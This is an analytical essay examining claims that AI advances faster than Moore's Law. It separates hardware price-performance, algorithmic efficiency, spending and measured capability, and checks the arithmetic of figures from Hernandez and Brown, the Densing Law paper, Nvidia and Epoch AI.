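# Moore's Law, compression gains and the speed of AI progress

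## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

AI systems get cheaper to build and run because chip makers deliver more computing power per dollar than they did a few years ago, and because researchers find methods that need less computation for the same result. A common claim is that these gains multiply, so AI advances faster than Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Engineers, chief executives and journalists have all made versions of this claim, but they differ in which gains they multiply and in what they say is growing.

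### Moore's Law, as Moore stated it and as people use it

The law began as an argument about manufacturing cost. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each component gets cheaper. Beyond a certain point, more of the chips come out faulty and the cost per component rises again. At any given time, some number of components per chip makes the cost per component lowest. Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, put that number at 50 in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He noted that it had roughly doubled every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975, when he was at Intel, he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the law. The engineer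 Carver Mead named it Moore's Law.

Moore's doubling was in the number of components, not the speed of a computer or the price of a calculation, but people now use the phrase much more loosely. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*, a trade publication's reference entry, says the phrase has almost come to represent "whatever people want it to show". Many people use it for speed, which The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the chip industry, calls a misunderstanding, because transistor counts have kept rising since about 2006 while performance growth has slowed. Others use it for the price of computation. When two OpenAI researchers compared AI with Moore's Law in 2020, they said in a footnote to OpenAI's announcement that they meant a two-year doubling in computation per dollar, and added that the actual trend had recently slowed. The exact term for computing power per dollar spent on chips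 is price-performance.

The doubling time people quote for Moore's Law also varies. Doubling every two years gives a factor of 32 over a decade, while doubling every 18 months, a figure many people wrongly attribute to Moore, gives a factor of about 100. Anyone who claims that AI beats Moore's Law has picked one of these rates, often without saying which.

### Parameters, FLOP and effective compute

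A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters using many examples until the outputs are good. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the parameters. A developer pays for training once and for inference every time somebody uses the model, so inference makes up most of the bill for a successful product. Training and inference both consist mainly of additions and multiplications. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and researchers measure a model's computation in FLOP.

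Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method needs half the FLOP, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI gave the idea its standard form for AI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They held performance constant because scores on AI tests are hard to compare. Raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much harder than raising it from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points, and different tests use different units. They counted FLOP rather than parameters because, in their experience, research projects ran short of operations before memory or communication between chips. They counted the FLOP used in training rather than inference because they cared more about which systems people could build than about what those systems would cost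 to run.

Effective compute is the actual computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, using methods four times as efficient as those of 2020, the effective compute is 4 × 10^24 in 2020 FLOP. In its announcement, OpenAI compared this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of computation accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) describes effective compute as doubling every 12 months if each year's methods reach the same performance with half of the previous year's computation.

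*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a study of computation limits in AI regulation, stresses that effective compute is relative to a chosen performance measure, such as a model's error in predicting text it did not see in training. Choosing a different measure, or a different level of performance on the same measure, can give a different figure for the same model.

Effective compute also grows when developers spend more, even without better chips or methods. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs rose 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, the product of a 300,000-fold increase in physical computation and a 25-fold gain from algorithms. Doubling every two years gives only an eightfold increase over six years, so most of the growth in physical computation must have come from elsewhere, mainly from developers running more chips at once. For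 language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a stylised 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute since 2014 and attributes a little under two-thirds of it to physical computation. (Such a share makes sense only if growth is counted in powers of ten.) These figures do not measure how much more a dollar buys, which is what the comparison with Moore's Law usually concerns.

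### Three meanings of compression

People often describe the software half of the claim as compression, meaning that models shrink but keep their abilities. The word covers at least three kinds of saving, and increasing one doesn't necessarily increase the others and can even reduce them.

One is fewer operations for the same result, which is algorithmic efficiency again. Hernandez and Brown's best-known finding is an example. They found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, fell 44-fold in seven years. The model need not get smaller for this to happen, since it may just learn from fewer passes over the data.

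Another is fewer parameters. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure this in *Densing Law of LLMs* (large language models, the kind behind chatbots). They calculate how many parameters a model from a reference family would need to match the model under study. That number is the studied model's effective parameter size, and dividing it by the actual number of parameters gives the model's capability density. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

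A model with fewer parameters takes up less memory and needs less computation for each word it produces, but it doesn't necessarily take less computation to train. Xiao and colleagues use the common approximation that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). By that formula, halving the parameters and doubling the training text leaves the training computation unchanged. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better data, and note that Meta's Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. Some of the apparent compression therefore comes from developers using more computation in training to reduce the computation needed later.

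The remaining sense is quantisation, which means using fewer bits per parameter. A computer can store each parameter with 32 bits, or with 16, 8 or 4 at some loss of precision. Seven billion parameters fill 28 gigabytes at 32 bits and 3.5 gigabytes at 4. The number of parameters and operations stays the same, but each operation can take fewer resources on a chip with circuits for short numbers. Those circuits need fewer transistors, so designers fit more of them on a chip, and the chip's advertised speed then includes the saving. The Chip Letter lists this saving among the main sources of Nvidia's speed-ups. Multiplying the advertised speed by a separate gain from quantisation may therefore count one improvement twice. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) avoids this by using separate terms for the efficiency of the silicon, the number format and the model's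 architecture. It measures all of them against a reference version of the model that uses every parameter and one precision throughout.

The claim does not involve lossless data compression, which shrinks a file so that a computer can restore it bit for bit.

### Who makes the claim

The thought that software can keep up with hardware is older than today's AI. Hernandez and Brown cite a benchmark of 1,892 optimisation problems from industry and academia, on which successive versions of commercial software, with the hardware held fixed, doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. That comes to a factor of several hundred thousand, against about 1,500 from Moore's Law over the same period. (They also warn that the head of one of the software companies designed the benchmark and did the analysis.)

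Their own claim for AI was modest. They compared the 44-fold fall in training computation with the 11-fold gain that Moore's Law would have brought over the same years, observed that "hardware and algorithmic efficiency gains multiply", and recommended that any model of AI progress include both. They had few data points from a handful of tasks, and they declined to forecast whether the trend would last.

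Xiao and colleagues, of Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company ModelBest, went further in a corollary titled "Densing Law × Moore's Law". They estimate that the highest capability density among openly available language models doubles about every 3.3 months, while the computing power of chips at a given price doubles about every 2.1 years. They calculate that, with both trends combined, the effective parameter size that a chip of fixed price can run doubles every 88 days. They state the corollary for chips "of the same area", which is close to Moore's own subject, but calculate it for chips of the same price, which shows how easily the measure can change.

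The best-known slogan comes from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. In a conversation with Marc Benioff of Salesforce, quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO*, Huang called the pace of AI "easily Moore's law squared". He put Moore's Law at a factor of 100 per decade and AI at nearly 100,000. The square of 100 is 10,000, so his figure for AI is about ten times what his slogan implies. A factor of 100 per decade also requires a doubling every 18 months. Huang named some causes (graphics chips, machine-learning software, AI that helps to design new computers) but gave no separate figure for any of them, so it is hard to know what he was squaring.

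Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, based his comparison on prices. He wrote in his 2025 blog post *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that this is "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's Law, which he gave as "2x every 18 months". TechRadar objected that 18 months is not Moore's figure, but the correction hardly affects the contrast, since doubling every 18 months is a factor of about 1.6 a year and doubling every two years is about 1.4. Unlike other versions of the claim, Altman's does not multiply separate gains together, because the price a customer pays already reflects better chips and better methods, along with competition and the seller's profit margin.

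According to Digital Today, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, compared a roughly 50-fold improvement in performance with the fivefold improvement expected from Moore's Law. He also cited an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, and suggested that effective computing capacity could grow another thousandfold. Martindale (2026) reported on 30 September, in *The price of AI is crashing*, that AI prices are falling faster than the rate of Moore's Law, and faster than the prices of DNA sequencing and lithium batteries.

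### Three readings

These statements run together three propositions, each of which needs its own evidence:

- (a) The two gains compound.
- (b) The compound gain outruns Moore's Law.
- (c) The ability of AI systems grows at the compound rate.

Reading (a) is about cost. If a dollar buys twice as many FLOP, and a method needs half as many for the same result, the result costs a quarter of what it did. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the general form. If H is the function that turns an investment of i dollars into FLOP, and A is the function that turns FLOP into performance, then i dollars can buy performance A(H(i)). This reduces to a simple product of the two gains only if better methods cut the FLOP needed by the same factor at every scale. The two gains must also be distinct, or the product counts something twice, as it can with number formats.

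Reading (b) does not follow from (a) alone. If price-performance improves more slowly than Moore's Law, the product can exceed Moore's Law only if the gain from algorithms more than makes up the difference. Comparing with transistor counts may also give a different result from comparing with computing power per dollar.

Reading (c) is a different kind of claim, and writers tend to switch to it without saying so. Discover Magazine reported that the "performance" of AI systems had doubled about every six months for a decade, outpacing Moore's Law. The research it described, by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, had measured growth in the computational power used in AI systems, which is an input and not a measure of what the systems can do. Hernandez and Brown's figures cannot support the reading either, because they hold ability fixed by design. Altman's post contains an argument against it. The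 first of his three observations is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, and ability grows only linearly when resources grow exponentially. He adds that the economic value of each such step grows much faster than that. Efficiency figures could also understate progress. Hernandez and Brown thought that new abilities make up a larger part of progress than efficiency gains do, since a breakthrough may make something infeasible feasible with a lot of compute, and a measure that starts only once an ability exists will miss that change.

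## Do two growth rates multiplied give a faster one, and faster growth of what?

Reading (a), that the two gains compound, follows mostly from algebra. Let H be the number of FLOP that a dollar buys and A the number of results of a fixed quality that a FLOP produces. The number of results per dollar is then H × A. If H grows over time as e^(ht) and A as e^(at), their product grows as e^((h + a)t), so its growth rate is the sum of the two individual rates.

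Most writers give doubling times instead of rates. A quantity growing at rate r doubles in a time T = ln 2 / r, so adding the rates means adding the reciprocals of the doubling times:

1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂

When two growing quantities are multiplied, the product doubles faster than either of them, however slowly one grows. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years and algorithmic efficiency only every 50, the product doubles every 1.92 years and "beats Moore's Law". Any growth in the second factor is enough to beat it when the first already grows at that rate, so the size of the margin matters more than the fact of beating it. The combined doubling time can never be less than half the shorter of the two, and it reaches half when they are equal. Huang's "Moore's law squared", if taken literally, describes this case, with a doubling every year instead of every two.

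The product is still a plain exponential, so on a logarithmic axis it is a straight line, steeper than those for H and A. For progress to accelerate, h or a would have to rise over time, and the fact that two trends compound isn't evidence that either does.

### The 44-fold and 11-fold gains

Hernandez and Brown compared two gains from 2012 to 2019, 44-fold from algorithms and 11-fold from Moore's Law. Multiplied together, they give a 484-fold gain, which is about 8.9 doublings in 84 months, or one every 9.4 months. On its own, the algorithmic gain doubles every 15.4 months and the hardware gain every 24.3. (Hernandez and Brown round the algorithmic doubling time to 16 months, and combining 16 and 24 months gives 9.6.) Algorithms supply about 61% of the combined growth rate.

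The 11-fold gain from cheaper chips is separate from the 44-fold gain from software. The 44 is a reduction in the number of operations, and an operation counts as one whether a 2012 chip or a 2019 chip performs it. If training AlexNet cost $484 in 2012, the 2019 method would have cost $11 on the old chips, because it needs one forty-fourth of the operations. On chips that are 11 times cheaper per operation, it costs $1. Some readers take the 11 to be part of the 44, which would leave only a factor of four for software. It's an easy mistake to make, because OpenAI's announcement puts the 11 in brackets straight after the 44.

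Nobody has measured the 484, however. Hernandez and Brown measured the 44 and calculated the 11 from an assumed two-year doubling. They also cite DawnBench, a contest to train a more accurate classifier than AlexNet as cheaply as possible, where the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. The FLOP needed for the same accuracy had fallen only about tenfold, over some four years. Hernandez and Brown list cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips' capacity among the other causes, so a product of two factors can miss much of the change in cost.

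### The 88-day doubling

The same formula produces the combined doubling time of 88 days in Xiao and colleagues' paper. In their summary, they give the growth rate of capability density as about 0.007 a day, which means a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.007, or 99 days. Their hardware doubling time is 2.1 years, or 767 days. Combining the two gives 1/99 + 1/767 = 1/87.7, which rounds to 88 days.

Hardware accounts for only about 11% of that combined rate. If chips stopped improving, the doubling time would lengthen from 88 days to 99, whereas halving the growth rate of density would lengthen it to 157. Any uncertainty in the density estimate therefore applies almost fully to "Densing Law × Moore's Law".

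The body of the same paper also gives a slightly different fit, 0.0073 a day and a doubling every 95 days, which would make the combined figure about 84.5 days. The gap is small, but "88 days" is more precise than the underlying fits justify.

Xiao and colleagues describe the combined growth rate as the product of the two growth rates, which is a slip of wording. Density grows by a factor of 12.9 a year and chips by a factor of 1.39, and multiplying these factors gives combined growth by a factor of 17.9. The equivalent continuous rates, 2.56 and 0.33 a year, should be added, which gives 2.89. Multiplying them would give 0.84, slower than density alone. Their 88-day doubling time is based on the correct sum.

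### Conditions for multiplying

The multiplication works only if the units cancel. FLOP per dollar times results per FLOP gives results per dollar, but density is about parameters, so the densing calculation needs a link between parameters and FLOP. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a transformer, the standard design for language models, needs roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token it processes. Halving the parameters therefore roughly halves the computation per token, so the two rates can be multiplied for the computation needed to run a model.

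Multiplying the two growth rates works less well for the size of the largest model that a chip can run, which is what the 88 days are meant to describe. The chip must also hold the model's parameters in memory and fetch them. The magazine Asterisk reported in 2023 that peak FLOP per second had risen 90,000-fold in 20 years, while the rate at which memory delivers data had risen only 30-fold. A growth rate based on FLOP therefore overstates how fast the largest runnable model grows when memory is the limit.

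Both gains must also cover the same period. In their estimate of effective compute, Hernandez and Brown used a 25-fold algorithmic gain instead of the 44-fold one because their figure for physical computation stopped in 2018. Using 44 would have given a 13.2 million-fold rise instead of a 7.5 million-fold one. Xiao and colleagues matched their periods less closely. Their density series starts in February 2023, but their hardware trend comes from a 2023 study by Hobbhahn and colleagues, which must mostly describe older chips.

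Gains measured against different targets can't simply be multiplied. Hernandez and Brown report that GoogLeNet, a 2014 network design, cut the computation needed for AlexNet-level accuracy 4.3-fold. They also cite a 14-fold saving from batch normalisation, a technique that steadies the signals inside a network during training, but at a higher level of accuracy. Multiplying the two gives 60, more than the entire 44-fold gain at AlexNet-level accuracy up to 2019. They warn that efficiency gains may combine in a non-linear way that is hard to predict.

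Two growth rates should be multiplied only if they don't count the same improvement twice. The 44-fold figure excludes savings from shorter number formats and from keeping chips busier, so it can be multiplied by a hardware figure that includes both. But multiplying a fall in token prices by a hardware gain would count the hardware gain twice, because token prices already reflect it.

Multiplying past gains doesn't strictly require them to be independent, meaning that neither causes the other, though people usually add that condition. If both factors were measured properly, their product is right even when cheap computation caused some of the algorithmic progress. Independence does matter for forecasts. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that every doubling of computation per dollar brings half a doubling of algorithmic efficiency, because researchers can run more experiments. Between 2012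 and 2019, hardware would then have caused 1.7 of the roughly 5.5 algorithmic doublings. The combined gain of 484 would still be correct, but if price-performance then stopped improving, algorithmic efficiency would double every 22.5 months instead of every 15.4. A forecaster who treated the trends as separate would therefore be too optimistic. The density figures have the same problem, since much of the rise in density comes from training on more data, which takes more computation.

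### From effective compute to ability

If a pair of gains meets all these conditions, the number of results of a fixed quality that a dollar buys grows at the compound rate, or, if developers also spend more, effective compute does. Hernandez and Brown define effective compute by asking how much more computation developers would have needed to reach the abilities of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012, with more data and some tuning but "nothing more clever than that". Getting from effective compute to ability also requires knowing how performance depends on computation.

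Kaplan and colleagues fitted the classic scaling law for language models in 2020. They trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss, which is lower when a model better predicts the next token of text. When computation was allocated well, the loss fell in proportion to computation raised to the power of −0.050.

The exponent is small, so ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%, and twice the computation lowers it by 3.4%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the computation. If the law also held for effective compute, a 484-fold increase would lower the loss by 27%. The loss would halve in just under 16 years if effective compute doubled every 9.4 months, compared with 40 years if computation doubled every two years. A faster compound rate does bring faster improvement, but the loss falls at only a twentieth of the rate at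 which effective compute grows.

Even a pure power law can't continue forever, because text is partly unpredictable and some loss will remain however large the model. Kaplan and colleagues expected their trends to level off for this reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, includes this floor in the formula L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C is the computation, L∞ is the floor, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. (A here is not algorithmic efficiency.) Only the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by a constant fraction with each doubling of computation. The exponent also differs between experimental settings, so the 2020 value is best taken as a historical example of how small it can be.

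Loss is a technical quantity, and the tests people care about might respond more strongly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) on one scale, set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. In an analysis of data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, in September 2024. Among models not trained to do this, the best score had risen by 6 points a year.

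If ability grew exponentially on this scale, each year should add more points than the last. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at almost the same rate, 14.9 points a year, from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Progress did speed up when reasoning models arrived, but that was a one-time change of slope, which two steady exponentials multiplied together can't produce.

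Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index and fit an equation that accounts for the straight line. Capability C depends on training computation F as

C = k ln F + b

where k is the return to computation and b rises as algorithms improve. If effective compute grows as e^(gt), capability grows as kgt, and that is a straight line with slope kg. Doubling the growth rate of effective compute would double the slope. The line would be steeper but still straight.

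Ho and colleagues estimate k at about 0.168 and find that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on their original scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. By their equation, that takes a 26-fold annual increase in effective compute, since e^(0.55/0.168) is about 26. Algorithms supply about sixfold of this and larger training runs supply the rest, much of which comes from higher spending rather than better chips. So multiplying effective compute by 26 each year raises measured capability by the same amount each year. The 26-fold figure is shaky because k is estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and estimates of the algorithmic gain from the three families range from 1-fold to 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues also assume that an algorithmic improvement saves the same share of computation at every scale, which they lacked the data to test.

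On these measures, reading (c) is wrong as stated. A higher compound rate makes ability grow faster, but ability doesn't grow at the compound rate itself. Altman's first observation implies the same because it is logarithmic.

Defenders of the reading can answer that a small fall in loss may matter a great deal in practice. Kaplan and colleagues also wrote that smooth improvements in loss may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability. They suggested that the distance from the floor might be a better measure than the loss itself, and guessed, with much uncertainty, that the floor is near 1.7 on their scale. If so, a fall from 2.0 to 1.85 would cut the loss by only 7.5% but close half of the remaining distance to the floor.

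GPT-4, for example, took 60 to 150 times as much computation to train as GPT-3, according to outside estimates that Asterisk gave in 2023. By the 2020 law, that much computation would lower the loss by only about a fifth. But people who used both models saw a far larger difference than "a fifth" suggests, and Asterisk points to GPT-4's results on programming problems and the bar exam.

Long tasks show one way this can happen. A model may have to get every step of a task right. If it fails at 2% of steps, it has an even chance of finishing a 34-step task. If it fails at 1%, it has the same chance of finishing a 69-step task. Improving reliability by one percentage point therefore roughly doubles the length of task the model can finish half the time.

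A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues find that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a nearly straight line with their capability score (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). If the score rises by a steady 0.55 units a year, then ability measured by time horizon grows exponentially, about 7.6-fold a year.

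The time horizon still grows more slowly than effective compute. Combining the two equations shows that it rises as effective compute to the power of 0.62, so ten times the effective compute gives a time horizon about four times as long. The exponent ranges from roughly 0.44 to 0.74 across the three Llama families. Ability measured this way would grow at the compound rate only if the exponent were 1, and the definition of the time horizon doesn't require that.

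A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that none of these measures of ability has a natural scale. Going from a 50% chance of outscoring someone on a maths test to 73% and then to 88% is two equal steps on the kind of curve that the index uses, but these are hardly equal gains in mathematical ability. Ho and colleagues put neither dates nor computation into the model that produces the scores, so the straight line isn't built into the index. But their choice of curve does determine what counts as an equal step. Each step multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so the same steady progress would look exponential if plotted as odds.

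The forum post adds that agreement between the index and the time horizon is weaker support than it looks, because people design benchmarks with current models in mind. The acceleration that both measures showed in 2024 may therefore come partly from a shared flaw in measurement.

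## How fast is AI hardware improving, and how much of that is Moore's Law?

Writers take the growth rate for the hardware half of the claim from at least four different quantities: transistor density, the speed of a single chip, computing power per dollar, and the total computation that developers use. All four have grown, but at very different rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
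|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, if Moore's Law holds | 1.41× | 2 years | a rule, not a measurement |
| Speed of one chip, 16-bit numbers only | 1.32× | 2.5 years | 2008–2025 |
| Speed of one chip, raw AI performance | 1.6× | 1.5 years | since 2015 |
| Price-performance of AI chips sold | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 2023–2025 |
| Computation in frontier language-model training | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
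| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 |

### Transistors and the speed of one chip

Transistor density is the measure closest to Moore's own subject. In 2023 Asterisk reported that the density of the best chips was still growing exponentially. But the cost per transistor, which was the point of Moore's original argument, had stopped falling in 2011 and had since risen back to its level from around 2005. Asterisk expected transistor shrinking to reach physical limits around 2030, partly because light can't etch ever finer features and partly because heat makes very small transistors switch at random.

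Extra transistors let a chip do more operations at once, but they don't make each operation quicker, as clock speeds have been flat since 2004. The Chip Letter cites Epoch AI data in which the speed of AI hardware, always measured on 16-bit numbers, rose by 32% a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the growth in raw AI performance per chip at 60% a year. The gap probably comes largely from circuits for shorter numbers and for matrix arithmetic, which brought a jump in speed each time designers introduced them.

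### Computing power per dollar

If the claim is about cost, the relevant measure is price-performance, which has grown 49% a year since 2023 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November.

Epoch AI gets this figure by adding up the computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter, across 24 types, and dividing it by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that sell well therefore count for more. Each chip's computing power is its peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't change a chip's score, so the 49% mostly leaves out the gain from shorter number formats.

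Price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 and closely related chips. It then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The series covers only 12 quarters and essentially one change of generation, which is little data for fitting an exponential. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year, and a calculation from the first and last quarters alone gives about 40%. Moore's Law, as a doubling every two years, implies about 41% a year, so we can't conclude from these data that computing power per dollar grows faster than that.

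The study by Hobbhahn and colleagues (2023) that Xiao and colleagues used for their 88-day doubling found a slower rate, 39% a year or a doubling every 2.1 years, but it measured the trend across chips on offer, regardless of how many of each were bought. Its dataset, described in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2024), holds 53 chips used in machine-learning experiments from 2008 to 2023. A later edition of the chart, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), uses peak speed on 32-bit numbers and notes that modern training typically uses numbers with fewer bits and runs faster.

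The newer measure also mixes two kinds of price. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI prices those chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while its prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's profit margin. Using these prices, Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much computing power per dollar as an H100, and Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, only 2.3 times as much. Some of that difference comes from Nvidia's profit margin rather than from engineering. If spending shifted from Nvidia's chips to Google's, measured price-performance would rise even if no chip had improved.

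Other estimates are lower. Rahman (2024) estimated that performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year, and Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, still gives a doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. One comparison over nine years supports the higher figure. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 from 2016 at 5.5 times the price. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar, or 49% a year. But the P100 came out a year before the first chips with special circuits for matrix arithmetic, so the comparison includes a one-time gain from adding those circuits.

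A range of 30% to 50% a year seems fair. It includes only the price of the chips, not the servers around them, electricity or cooling.

### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

Nvidia itself claims much larger gains for its chips. At a company conference in 2018, Jensen Huang said the chips had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, compared with the tenfold gain he credited to Moore's Law, and he announced "a new law". According to The Chip Letter, IEEE Spectrum then named it Huang's Law, and in 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported Nvidia's figure of a 317-fold gain between November 2012 and May 2020, which means more than doubling every year.

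Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has since broken the gain down into factors. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), an article on Nvidia's blog, reports his account of a 1,000-fold rise in single-chip inference performance over about a decade. The last column below gives each factor's share of that rise, calculated as the factor's logarithm divided by the logarithm of 1,000.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of logarithmic growth |
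|---|---|---|
| Shorter and simpler number formats | 16× | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% |
| Process technology (smaller transistors) | 2.5× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% |

Complex instructions reduce the overhead of handling each instruction, which comes on top of the arithmetic itself. In 2012, the largest instruction on Nvidia's chips multiplied two numbers and added a third. Later chips multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction, which spreads the overhead over many operations. Another gain comes from sparsity, which means skipping parameters that hardly affect the result. This gain comes partly from software, because the model must have enough of those parameters.

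Process technology, the part that corresponds to Moore's Law, gave a 2.5-fold gain out of the 1,000-fold total as Nvidia moved from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre manufacturing. The other three factors would have given a 400-fold gain without it. (The Chip Letter puts the contribution of process technology at one-fortieth of the total, but 2.5 is one four-hundredth of 1,000.) Doubling every two years would have given a 32-fold gain over the same decade.

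Dally's split probably understates how much the other gains depended on smaller transistors. Joel Hruska of the technology site ExtremeTech argued in 2020 that Huang's Law can't exist independently of Moore's Law, and Asterisk named smaller transistors and more cores as the two main causes of faster graphics chips. If a circuit that multiplies blocks of numbers fits on a chip only because the transistors shrank, the gain could be credited to either the circuit's design or the smaller transistors.

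The thousandfold gain is also per chip rather than per dollar. The H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, six times the P100's price of about $5,700 in 2016. The largest source of the gain, smaller number formats, is also nearly exhausted. According to Epoch AI, common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can shrink little or no further. Without the 16-fold gain from number formats, Dally's total falls to 62.5-fold, or about 51% a year over ten years instead of almost 100%. The Chip Letter accordingly defends only a weak form of Huang's Law, in which AI chips improve faster than Moore's Law for a while and then slow down.

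### Spending, the factor the claim leaves out

The computation used to train frontier language models has grown far faster than any of these hardware rates. Epoch AI estimates about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Better chips explain only part of it. On its dashboard, Epoch AI also reports that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and multiplying that by the gain in price-performance gives

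3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

which is close to the measured growth in computation. So developers train with five times as much computation each year mainly because they spend 3.5 times as much money.

Effective compute includes gains from better algorithms as well as growth in physical compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows about 15.6-fold a year. The tripling is an assumed round figure, which is examined in the next section.

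| Factor | Growth per year | Share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.5× | 45.6% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× (assumed) | 39.9% |
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 14.5% |

Spending accounts for about 46% of the growth, algorithms for 40% and cheaper computing power for 15%. That 15% is Moore's Law only if the term loosely means improvement in computing power per dollar, because much of it comes from chip design rather than smaller transistors.

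The claim that two gains multiply applies only to the last two rows. Together, those two gains cut the cost of a fixed result by a factor of 4.5 each year, and algorithms account for almost three-quarters of the improvement.

These shares are rough because the three rates come from different periods. The computation trend starts in 2020, the price-performance trend covers chips sold from 2023 to 2025, and the algorithmic rate is based on other models and years. If price-performance improves by the slower rate of 32% a year, the hardware share falls to 11% and the product of spending and hardware is 4.6 instead of 5.2. A product of 4.6 is still within the interval for computation, so the close match between 5.2 and 5 is weak evidence that price-performance improves by 49% a year.

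A separate Epoch AI analysis provides stronger support. It splits the growth of training computation since 2018 into three physical causes: chips got faster by a factor of 1.41 a year, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for just over a quarter of the growth, compared with 24% for price-performance in the calculation from costs. Chip speed and price-performance aren't quite the same, because developers paid more for the faster chips. Even so, by both methods, about three-quarters of the growth came from developers using more chips for longer.

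Sales data show a similar split for the industry as a whole. In the table that Epoch AI publishes with its price-performance estimate, spending on the chips it tracks rises from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Spending therefore rose 16-fold, while the computing power each dollar bought rose 2.5-fold. Combined, these increases raised the computing power sold per quarter about 40-fold, and spending again accounted for three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

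Individual companies have raised spending just as steeply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's list of recent findings, *Our latest work*.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a commentary on the industry, puts the growth in the world's AI computing capacity since the start of 2022 at 1,000-fold. It attributes much of this to factories that already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. The industry can make that switch only once, so this source of growth can run out in a way that better engineering doesn't. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Hints of a further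 slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

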